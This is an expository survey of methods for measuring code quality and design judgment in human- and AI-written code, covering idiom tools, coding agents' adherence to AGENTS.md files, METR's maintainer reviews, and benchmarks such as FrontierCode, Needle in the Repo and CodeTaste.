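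In one Microsoft code review, a reviewer objected to the parameter names `res` and `str`, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Researchers who read 169 Microsoft code reviews found feedback on conventions in 38% of them and on naming in 24%.

Allamanis and colleagues tested whether the tool could recover the names programmers had chosen in a file it had not been trained on. When it made suggestions at half the possible places, 94% were correct. The figure for spacing and line breaks was 98%. The test assumes that the existing name is correct, so the researchers also sent 18 patches to five popular projects, which accepted 14 of them.

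A tool like this could replace every distinctive name with a common one. To avoid this, Naturalize treats all rare names as a single special token, so it can predict that a rare name belongs in a certain place. At reasonable thresholds, it still proposed replacing about 20% of the names it had never seen.

In separate work the same year, Allamanis and Charles Sutton built Haggis, a tool that mines idioms longer than a single name. It searches the syntax trees of many programs for recurring fragments with gaps, such as the usual way to open a file, use it and close it. It keeps a fragment if treating it as one unit makes the collection easier to predict. No one has to list the idioms beforehand, but frequency is still the only evidence that a fragment is worth imitating.

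In one case, the tool Naturalize found a real inconsistency in JUnit, a Java testing framework, but recommended the wrong fix. It proposed renaming a variable from `e` to `t`, and JUnit's developers refused because their convention was to use `e`. When the researchers showed them the places where JUnit used `t`, the developers changed those instead.

Conformity to existing code is not the same as good judgment. While most of a project's files still use an unwanted pattern, a patch that repeats it scores well for conformity, and one that follows the new design scores badly. The `LOG_WARNING()` helper was also new to its project, so a model trained on the older code would probably have rated the stray `std::cerr` lines as more natural.

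### Pythonic idioms

Rules avoid the dependence on frequency, because a person decides what counts as an idiom. Python has the best-studied set. Its programmers call code "Pythonic" when it uses constructs such as the list comprehension, which replaces this loop:

```python
names = []
for user in users:
    if user.active:
        names.append(user.name)
```

with one line:

```python
names = [user.name for user in users if user.active]
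```

A detector can parse the program and look for an empty list followed by a loop that only appends to it, perhaps under a condition. It must also check that nothing else in the loop depends on the half-built list. *Making Python Code Idiomatic by Automatic Refactoring Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2022) describes a tool that finds and rewrites such code, and proposes treating non-idiomatic code as a new kind of code smell. Newer tools, such as the one in *Refactoring to Pythonic Idioms* (2024), combine rules with a large language model.

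It is less clear whether the rewritten code is better. *Automated Refactoring of Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2025) reviews the evidence on performance. List comprehensions generally ran faster than equivalent loops in artificial snippets, and Leelaprute and colleagues found that Pythonic code could save time and memory in large-scale data processing. But another study in the review, intended to settle disagreement about performance, found that an idiom's effect is not always straightforward.

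The claim that idioms make code more readable rests largely on opinion. Experienced Python developers say that idioms make code cleaner and easier to maintain, but some developers who received automatic rewrites worried about readability. The 2022 paper describes the online advice as anecdotal. Some of the researchers who build these tools later worked on translating idioms back into plain code to explain them to readers. Readability depends on the reader. A count of idioms can show that code looks like an experienced Python programmer's work, but not that the next person will edit it faster.

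### When a model wrote the code

Predictability scores are harder to interpret for AI-written code than for human code. A large language model writes code by choosing likely tokens, so if another language model scores that code as likely, the score may show only that a model wrote it. The two models may even have learned from the same public repositories.

Improta and colleagues avoided large neural models as scorers partly for this reason. They trained separate n-gram models on the human functions and on each AI model's functions, then tested every scorer on code it had not seen. They report some results as perplexity, $2^H$, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each token. In Python, the scorer trained on ChatGPT's code had a perplexity of about 31 on DeepSeek's code and 38 on ChatGPT's own. On human code, the scorers trained on AI output had perplexities of 88 to 89.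 Used as a measure of idiom, one of these scorers would have ranked the AI code far above the human code, but the ranking would not have measured quality.

Names and literal values can also hide how predictable AI code is. Tested against its own style, ChatGPT's Python was slightly less predictable than human Python, at 5.26 bits per token against 5.06. When the researchers replaced names and literal values with placeholders, ChatGPT's code became the more predictable of the two, at about 0.82 bits per token against 0.95. This fits their wider finding that AI code is more templated.

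The link between predictability and defects also depends on whether a person or a model wrote the code. With code size held constant, less predictable human Python had slightly more Pylint warnings (a correlation of 0.06). For DeepSeek and Qwen the correlations were −0.18 and −0.14, so their more predictable code tended to have more warnings. Improta and colleagues attribute this to boilerplate that triggers the same warnings repeatedly. All three correlations are weak, and Pylint warnings are not confirmed bugs, but the results don't support treating predictability as a sign of quality in code from different authors.

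A fairer test would train the scorer only on a project's human-written code from before the team used agents, and compare each agent's patch with a human patch for the same task. This would reduce the circularity, but an agent could still score well by sticking to the most common constructions.

### Conventions written for agents

Many projects now state their conventions in a file that coding agents read, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent adds the file to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, and warns that the file has no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed it.

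A team can write rules telling agents not to copy old bad habits, and researchers can check whether the agents follow them. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared files of such rules with 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, of which 6,552 were explicit, concrete and checkable from the resulting files. "Run the linter", for example, isn't checkable this way because it may leave no trace in the files. Another model wrote a checking script for each of the 6,552 instructions, and 4,123 scripts passed the researchers' automatic tests. Only 2,053 of the instructions with passing scripts applied to any commit in the sample.

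On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but they followed most instructions either every time (54.4%) or never (37.3%). Some of this split comes from small samples, since the typical instruction applied to only three commits. Even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, though, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never.

Compliance averaged 63.6% for implementation details, 49.2% for testing, and 38.2% for architecture, the category closest to design judgment. The architecture average comes from 40 instructions, though, and the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GitHub Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, but they worked in different projects under different rules, so comparing their averages is not a fair way to rank them.

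The scripts were also unreliable. One of the researchers checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. Some required the exact file name that the instructions had given as an example, which makes compliance look too low. Others reported success when they found nothing relevant, which makes it look too high. Voria and colleagues also had no comparison group without the instructions. An agent that names Java methods in the usual way complies with a rule that requires this, whether or not the rule influenced it.

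*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) largely removed that last problem by using a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The rule required agents to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function they added or changed. Agents attempted each of 86 tasks from ten repositories three times with each of four wordings of the rule. A session counted as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

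| Agent's model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in qwen-code, so the difference in software may explain part of the large gap between the pairs. Each style of wording was also tested with only a single sentence, and another sentence in the same style might do better or worse. Even so, an agent's convention score clearly depends on the convention's wording as well as on the agent.

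Tsuchida and colleagues also cite OctoBench, a benchmark on which agents followed individual instructions 79.75% to 85.64% of the time. At those rates, an agent given ten instructions for one task would follow all ten only about 10% to 21% of the time, if the failures were independent.

Even high compliance would not be evidence of taste. Adding `# @tracked` to a function takes no design judgment, and an agent that obeys every written rule can still make bad choices about anything the file doesn't cover.

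## Ratings by maintainers and other experts

Maintainers can judge the parts of a patch that no written rule covers. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked scores on SWE-bench Verified by asking maintainers whether they would merge AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers refused more than half, but they also refused about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

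### METR's study of test-passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Five models wrote the patches: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests reject good patches, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of the 27 issues those 31 covered.

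The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them where a patch came from. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and both choices favoured the agents.

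The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, a random half of the fixes that the projects had merged for these issues. They accepted 68%, whereas perfectly consistent reviewers applying unchanged standards would have accepted all 47. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted ones. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues but satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

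### How far the baseline could move

Forty-seven patches are not many. The usual 95% interval for the baseline is

$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{47}} \approx 0.68 \pm 0.13$$

or roughly 55% to 81%. METR says that its published intervals leave this uncertainty out. With a baseline of 55%, the average adjusted acceptance rate would be about 41% and the gap about 16 points. With a baseline of 81%, the figures would be 28% and 30 points. The gap is substantial either way, and it would disappear only if the true baseline were about 40%.

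Maintainers refused 32% of the human patches. METR treats these refusals as noise, and some of them probably are. The maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that many refusals were over small points. But some refusals may have been correct, because the merged fix had a fault or because the project's standards have risen since. The 68% baseline may also be too high, since maintainers could have recognised some of the old fixes. Dividing by 0.68 corrects only for good patches that reviewers refuse, so the adjusted scores are too high if reviewers also accept some bad ones.

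METR's study doesn't provide a useful kappa. Every human patch had received the same verdict the first time, so the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement of 68%, and kappa is zero whatever the maintainers decide on the second reading. METR also divided the scikit-learn patches between the two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones, so the results don't show how often two maintainers of one project agree.

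### Functional faults among the refusals

Taste accounts for only part of the gap. The maintainers could refuse a patch for not properly fixing the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards. Many of the refused patches had functional faults that the tests had missed. Each refusal was recorded under only one main reason, so a patch listed as a functional failure may also have been badly written.

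Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its test-passing patches. They accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The merge rate alone does not show these differences, so measuring taste requires the maintainers' reasons as well as their verdicts.

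There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. Among models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

METR does not claim that agents are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

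OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leakage of benchmark material into training data. Leakage could raise both of METR's rates, since a model that had memorised the original fix might satisfy the maintainers as well as the tests.

### FrontierCode's rubrics

METR's method needs a new round of reviews for every new model. FrontierCode, the Cognition benchmark that includes the `LOG_WARNING()` task, avoids this by having maintainers turn their standards into a rubric, which software then applies to any number of patches. At its launch in June 2026, it had 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories, written by more than 20 maintainers. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and agents have to use the codebase and some general guidelines to infer what else a maintainer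 wants.

Each criterion in a rubric is either a blocker, which would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, or a non-blocker, such as readability or type safety, which counts towards quality. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when a patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

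Blockers can concern design as well as correctness. The stray `std::cerr` lines broke one, so an otherwise perfect patch containing them would score zero.

| Property | Check |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The maintainer's tests must pass on the patched code |
| Build, style checks and existing behaviour | A command must finish without errors |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the old code |
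| Scope | The patch must stay within limits on files and size, and sometimes within one part of a file |
| Code quality | An LLM's score for the patch, based on a written prompt, must reach a threshold |

The check on the agent's own tests addresses a common weakness. A test that passes before the fix can't detect the problem the fix is meant to solve. But a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason. For example, any test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` will fail on a version of the project that lacks the function, even if the test checks nothing useful about the warning.

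The scope limits penalise agents for rewriting code unrelated to the task, but they rely on the maintainer to foresee how much code a good solution might need to change. Lu and colleagues allow for different solutions in another way, with a tool that uses an LLM to adapt the tests when, for example, a patch uses a different function name.

The benchmark relies on an LLM judge to apply the maintainer's standard for idiom and readability, and such judges have their own biases. Cognition's quality control tests the whole rubric. Each task's author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid alternative to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The author must also write four solutions with different scores between 0% and 100%. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts far fewer wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, with a false positive rate 81% lower.

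### Scores on three versions

Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reported its score at the best level. Claude Opus 4.8 led at launch, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on Main (the hardest 100 tasks) and 13.4% on Diamond (the hardest 50). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, scored 3.8% on Diamond and 16% on Main.

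Version 1.1 followed, and then a new set of tasks in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists scores on both for eight models, with the 1.1 figures coming from Main:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
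| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The top score on Main rose from 34.3% to 54.6%, but the models and the benchmark both changed, so the rise is not a direct measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run under version 1.1 scores zero if Cognition flags it for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution. Cognition had warned that adjustments to the benchmark might change the rankings. A fair comparison would need the same model's score under both sets of rules.

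Version 2.0 is a harder test. It draws on 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Its tasks also have 43% more blockers, which alone can lower scores even if the code is no worse. A patch with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent blockers would pass them all 60% of the time, but with fourteen blockers it would do so 49% of the time. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere, and failing one of those is a functional fault.

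Cognition reported on X that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set. Failed patches score zero, so the patches that passed must have averaged about 93%. The blockers therefore determine most of the score, either because the passing patches met nearly all the non-blocking quality criteria or because those criteria carried little weight.

Small differences in the table mean little. The top two models on version 1.1 are 1.3 points apart, which is little more than one task out of 100. The Context's *FrontierCode*, a commentary on the launch, reports developers' complaints that the scores had no error bars and that reporting each model's best reasoning level could inflate results. Models also ran in different agent software, and some may do better in software other than what Cognition used.

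### Cognition's interest in the results

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. The opening paragraph of its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises SWE-2's score of 50.0% on version 1.1. Seven weeks later, Cognition published the table in which SWE-2 falls from third place to sixth, and its willingness to do so counts in its favour. The figures also show no clear sign that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, since SWE-2 beats Kimi K3, the model it was built from, by about six points on both versions.

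At launch, Cognition said it had no plans to release the tasks, because published tasks tend to end up in training data. Keeping them private protects the scores from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether a blocker is reasonable. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements the tests assume, and checks for leakage. A company with private tasks could publish at least some of this and show the rest to an independent auditor in confidence.

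Silas Alberti of Cognition, one of FrontierCode's creators, says "we trust no eval" in Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*. Alongside benchmarks, the company has its "highest-taste developers" use each new model for a real day of work and decide whether they would keep the code.

### Consistent judgment and objective judgment

The Context argues that this quality control makes subjective judgment more consistent and easier to trace, but doesn't make it objective. Someone still has to decide which criteria are blockers and how much weight to give each of the others. A second jsonschema maintainer might have treated chained warning lines as a preference rather than a blocker, and every patch that failed only that criterion would then have received a high score instead of zero.

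The Context also replies to a commenter who doubted that anyone could measure quality in AI code when people can't agree on it in human code. The reply is that a measurement doesn't need universal agreement. FrontierCode can measure whether these maintainers would merge a patch into these repositories, even if it doesn't measure code quality in general. The reply is stronger if taste means choosing what suits a particular project, as Goedecke defines it, because the maintainer is then the right person to set the standard.

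But a maintainer's written standard can differ from what the project merges. In version 1.0, 60% of the reference solutions differed from the pull request that the project had accepted, and in version 2.0, 80% do. Some of the changes fix real mistakes. During one audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's merged code, which Cognition then reported to the maintainers. The rubrics therefore describe what maintainers want after more than 40 hours of thought. That may be a better standard than their everyday decisions, but a project might still merge a patch that fails it.

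### How far experts agree

The largest set of expert ratings predates coding agents. *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) reports about 2,000 assessments of Java classes by 70 professionals, including software engineers, quality analysts and researchers. The classes came from five open-source and four commercial projects. The raters saw one class at a time and marked how far they agreed with five statements, from "This code is easy to read" to "Overall, this code is maintainable", on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

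The experts disagreed significantly in 17% of cases. To get one label for each of 519 classes, Schnappinger and colleagues estimated how error-prone each rater was, then calculated the most probable true answer. Understandability mattered more to the experts' overall verdicts than any other narrower quality. Commented-out code, hardcoded values and poor comments also made them think less of a class.

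The 17% may understate how often experts would disagree about ordinary code, because Schnappinger and colleagues used static metrics to choose the classes and deliberately included more extreme cases than a random sample would contain. Experts tend to agree about extremes. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), experts ranked eight code snippets by difficulty over three rounds. They consistently put the same two among the easiest and another two among the hardest, and differed mainly over the ones in between. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer's account of working with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, similarly says that developers broadly agree on avoiding huge functions and duplicated code but have many valid ways to write the rest.

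The ranking exercise also shows how much a procedure can increase agreement. It used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.74 in the first round to 0.85 in the second and 0.93 in the last. The first figure is the best guide to the experts' independent views. The later rise could have come from experts noticing things they had missed or giving way to the majority, and W doesn't show which.

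### Metrics against expert labels

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) tested whether tools could reproduce the experts' verdicts on the 304 open-source files in the dataset. At least three experts had rated each file, and 78% of the files were maintainable by majority verdict. The tools included CodeHealth, which scores a file by its code smells, Microsoft's Maintainability Index, two measures from SonarQube, and a machine-learning model trained on the dataset itself. The paper also tested a simple rule that classifies any file with more than 275 lines as unmaintainable.

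| Method | Unmaintainable files it found | Share of its warnings that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 81% | 83% | 0.97 |
| CodeHealth below 9 | 77% | 89% | 0.95 |
| More than 275 lines | 71% | 87% | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index below 20 | 55% | 64% | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's estimated repair time | 50% | 75% | 0.86 |
| SonarQube's maintainability rating | 12% | 11% | 0.60 |

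AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random maintainable file above a random unmaintainable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CodeHealth and line count tie on AUC. CodeHealth's default threshold does slightly better than a threshold of 275 lines, finding about four more of the roughly 67 unmaintainable files. Borg and colleagues ran no statistical tests. They argue that CodeHealth is still more useful because it identifies code smells that a developer can fix, while a line count shows only that the file is long.

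Tornhill, Borg and Ezzouhri also have a stake in the result. Tornhill founded CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and is the metric's main developer. Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri had been an intern there. They disclose these ties and published their data and code.

The line count may have done well partly because of how the ratings were made. Besides judging whether a class was maintainable overall, raters had to say whether it "should be split up into smaller pieces", which could have drawn their attention to its size. The extra extreme cases would also help any metric related to length. Still, the result agrees with El Emam and colleagues' work on faults, in which design metrics added nothing detectable once size was held constant.

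SonarQube's rating failed because it divides the estimated time to fix a file's problems by the estimated time to write the file, so a few trivial warnings can give a very small file a bad rating. A five-line class with three warnings got a D on a scale from A to E. The file with the worst rating was also small, and the experts considered it maintainable. When the rating flagged a file as hard to maintain, it was right only 11% of the time, while picking files at random would have been right about 22% of the time.

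Borg and colleagues report that CodeHealth "outperforms the average human expert", with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.88. F1 combines precision (the share of files labelled maintainable that were maintainable) with recall (the share of maintainable files that got the label). Both scores look better than they should because most of the files were maintainable. A program that called every file maintainable would also score 0.88, the same as the average expert.

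They also report that the average expert agreed with the consensus 70% of the time. This is probably agreement on the exact four-point answer, because the expert's precision and recall, both 0.88, imply about 81% agreement on whether a file was maintainable. By the same arithmetic, Cohen's kappa with the consensus would be about 0.45 for one expert and about 0.72 for the line count. The expert would find only about 57% of the unmaintainable files.

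The result means that a team trying to predict a panel's verdict on old Java files gains little from asking one more person. It doesn't show that a line count measures taste better than an expert does, because the standard of success was the experts' majority verdict, which is more reliable than a single rater's.

Matching the panel's ratings also doesn't show that those ratings were right. Schnappinger and colleagues defined maintainability as the estimated future effort of maintaining a class, so each rating was a forecast. They chose older releases of some projects, including the design tool ArgoUML, so that later researchers could compare the forecasts with the actual maintenance effort. ArgoUML supplied 74 of the 304 files. Its lead maintainer told Borg and colleagues that nobody had changed the product's code between 2010 and 2020.

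## Benchmarks that test design choices directly

Experts who rate a software design are predicting how well it will handle changes that may never be made. A benchmark designer can avoid that problem by choosing the change. The designer builds a task in which one design choice matters, then writes a program to check which choice the agent made. The check is easy to repeat on every new model, but someone has to decide beforehand which choice is right.

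### A change request with a hidden check on structure

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) has 21 tasks of this kind, set in small C++ repositories. Each task creates one main temptation to weaken the repository's design, such as by duplicating code or adding an unnecessary dependency.

In one task, the repository already has a pipeline that parses and validates filters. The agent has to add support for filters typed on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A maintainable patch converts the text into the existing filter format and passes it to the pipeline. A shortcut parses the numbers and sorts the errors itself, so developers then have two sets of validation rules to keep consistent.

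The agent sees the code and an ordinary request that doesn't mention reuse. Hidden functional tests check that the new filters work. A structural probe looks for signs of a second parser, such as calls to `std::stoi` (which turns text into an integer) and copies of the error messages outside the validation files. A patch has to pass both checks. None of the 23 configurations that Zhu and colleagues tested solved this task.

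Eleven of the tasks involve several requests in a row, so the agent has to build on its own earlier choices. The simplest asks for a function that adds two integers, then for support for `float` and `double`, and finally for `long long`. Seventeen configurations wrote a separate definition for each type:

```cpp
int       add(int a, int b)             { return a + b; }
float     add(float a, float b)         { return a + b; }
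double    add(double a, double b)       { return a + b; }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }
```

All 17 passed the functional tests and failed the probe, which wanted one generic definition:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Of the 23 configurations, 11 were agents that could explore the repository and 12 were models called directly. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both running as agents, did best, each solving 12 of the 21 tasks. On average, agents solved 45.0% of the tasks and models called directly solved 28.2%. Configurations solved 53.5% of the single-request tasks but only 20.6% of those with several requests.

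These pass rates are not design scores, as the full set of outcomes shows:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 175 | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the probe | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests, passed the probe | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 42 | 8.7% |

Most of the failed runs had broken or incomplete functionality. The agents could read files but couldn't compile or run anything, so they probably failed some runs that they would have passed in normal use. The best measure of design alone is the share of working patches that failed the probe, which was 27% (64 of 239). Three tasks account for 48 of those 64 failures. The paper's counts conflict, because its task-by-task table lists only 32 such failures.

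The results for each kind of pressure are even less reliable. Dependency control looks hardest, with 2 successes in 46 runs, but those runs cover only two tasks, and each configuration attempted each task once.

### Told what to do, or only where to look

*Needle in the Repo* tests whether an agent preserves a design while adding a feature. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests refactoring, improving the structure of code without changing what it does. The benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, contains 100 large refactorings that developers made in 87 open-source repositories, covering six programming languages. The average refactoring changed about 2,600 lines across 92 files.

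For each refactoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules that a program can check. An additive rule describes a pattern that the refactoring introduced, and a reductive rule describes one that it removed. The model couldn't see the developers' patch, but a tool rejected any rule that didn't fit the code before and after it. A patch's alignment score is then

$$A = \text{pass} \times \frac{\text{rules met}}{\text{all rules}}$$

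where "pass" is 1 if the patch causes no major regression in the project's tests and 0 otherwise. A typical task has about 18 additive and 63 reductive rules. A patch that met 9 of the additive rules and 45 of the reductive ones would score 54/81, or 67%, if it passed the tests.

Agents attempted every task in two forms. The instructed form describes the refactoring in about 1,900 characters. The open form averages 38 characters, as in "Improve internal organization and naming" for the Java testing library Mockito. In the open form, agents either started editing at once, wrote a plan first, or wrote five plans. When they wrote five, an LLM that knew the developers' refactoring picked the plan closest to it.

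| Model | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, one plan | Open, closest of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.2's score fell by about 62 points when it had to choose the refactoring itself. Its patches met only 10.6% of the rules, down from 89.0% when it was instructed. Broken code doesn't explain the fall, since the patches passed the tests more often when GPT-5.2 chose the refactoring (87%) than when it was instructed (76%). GPT-5.2 could carry out most of the developers' designs but rarely chose the same ones itself.

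In Mockito, the developers had split one large package into five. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected misspelled class names when told to start immediately. When GPT-5.2 instead wrote five plans, an LLM that had seen the developers' solution chose the closest one. Following that plan, GPT-5.2 moved code into all five packages and met 22.5% of the rules. This shows that GPT-5.2 could propose something like the developers' design, but not that it would have chosen it.

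LogicStar's *CodeTaste* leaderboard still listed only these five models in late November 2026. Newer models appear in Scale AI's *SWE Atlas*, which has 70 refactoring tasks graded by tests and by an LLM judge using an expert's rubric. Claude Fable 5 leads with 54.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6% and GPT-5.5 at 44.8%. The models often copy code into a new shared module without deleting the original. On a sample of 30 tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from under 20% to 45% in eight months. The prompts specify what to extract or move, so the improvement is in carrying out designs. Nobody has published comparable figures on whether newer models are better at choosing designs.

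### Design rules from code review

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, took their design constraints from developers' code review discussions. An LLM extracted the constraints from review threads in six projects, and two annotators checked which ones were relevant to which issues. The benchmark, published in April 2026, has 1,787 constraints attached to 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Three LLMs vote on whether a patch satisfies each constraint, violates it or isn't covered by it.

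One constraint comes from Django, a Python web framework. A function that locks files should catch `BlockingIOError`, the error for a file that is already locked, and let other errors through. The agents' patch caught every `OSError`, a broader class that includes failures unrelated to locking.

On the SWE-bench Verified issues, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied the design constraints. Those lower figures count a patch as unsatisfactory if none of its constraints applied, which was true of 13% to 24% of patches across the whole study. Excluding such patches, 43% to 57% met every applicable constraint, depending on the agent, so violations were still common.

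Yu and colleagues also report almost no association between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints, with a Cramér's V of at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They say they excluded patches to which no constraint applied, but for at least three of the seven agents, the published value matches a calculation that counts those patches as violations. The true strength of the association is therefore uncertain.

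Agents improved only a little when they received the relevant constraints and a chance to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and every model except GPT-5 then passed fewer tests. The gain was much smaller than the one instructions produced in CodeTaste, perhaps because the agent still has to work out when and how a constraint applies. Some of the remaining violations may be grading errors, since the three LLM graders matched human judgments only 80.8% of the time.

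Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, has the same difficulty in *ANCHOR* (2026), an October benchmark that checks patches against a list of engineering constraints. It completed 43.6% of the tasks but met every constraint on the list in only 19.0%. The second figure is strict because it counts lower-priority constraints even when a more important one overrode them. Adding the constraints barely reduced completion, which was 45.3% without them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an earlier study in which adding structural constraints cut the share of tests passed by 27 points on average.

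### Other scores and attempts to raise them

Most research on improving AI code measures quality less directly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making code more maintainable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve. Maintainability studies mostly used static metrics, warnings from code checkers or LLM judges. On one benchmark, LLM judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

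Some benchmarks state the desired quality in the prompt, which tests instruction-following more than judgment. One of these, NoFunEval, scores some edits by their textual similarity to a reference edit, so a good improvement written differently gets a low score.

Kadam then re-ran ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several solutions and a program keeps the one it ranks highest, based largely on a static analyzer's results. On measures that the ranking didn't use, best-of-n matched or beat quality prompts, planning, self-criticism and a reviewer agent, each in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. Feeding the analyzer's warnings back to the model beat best-of-n only at reducing those warnings, and an LLM judge rated the resulting code lower than best-of-n's for all four models.

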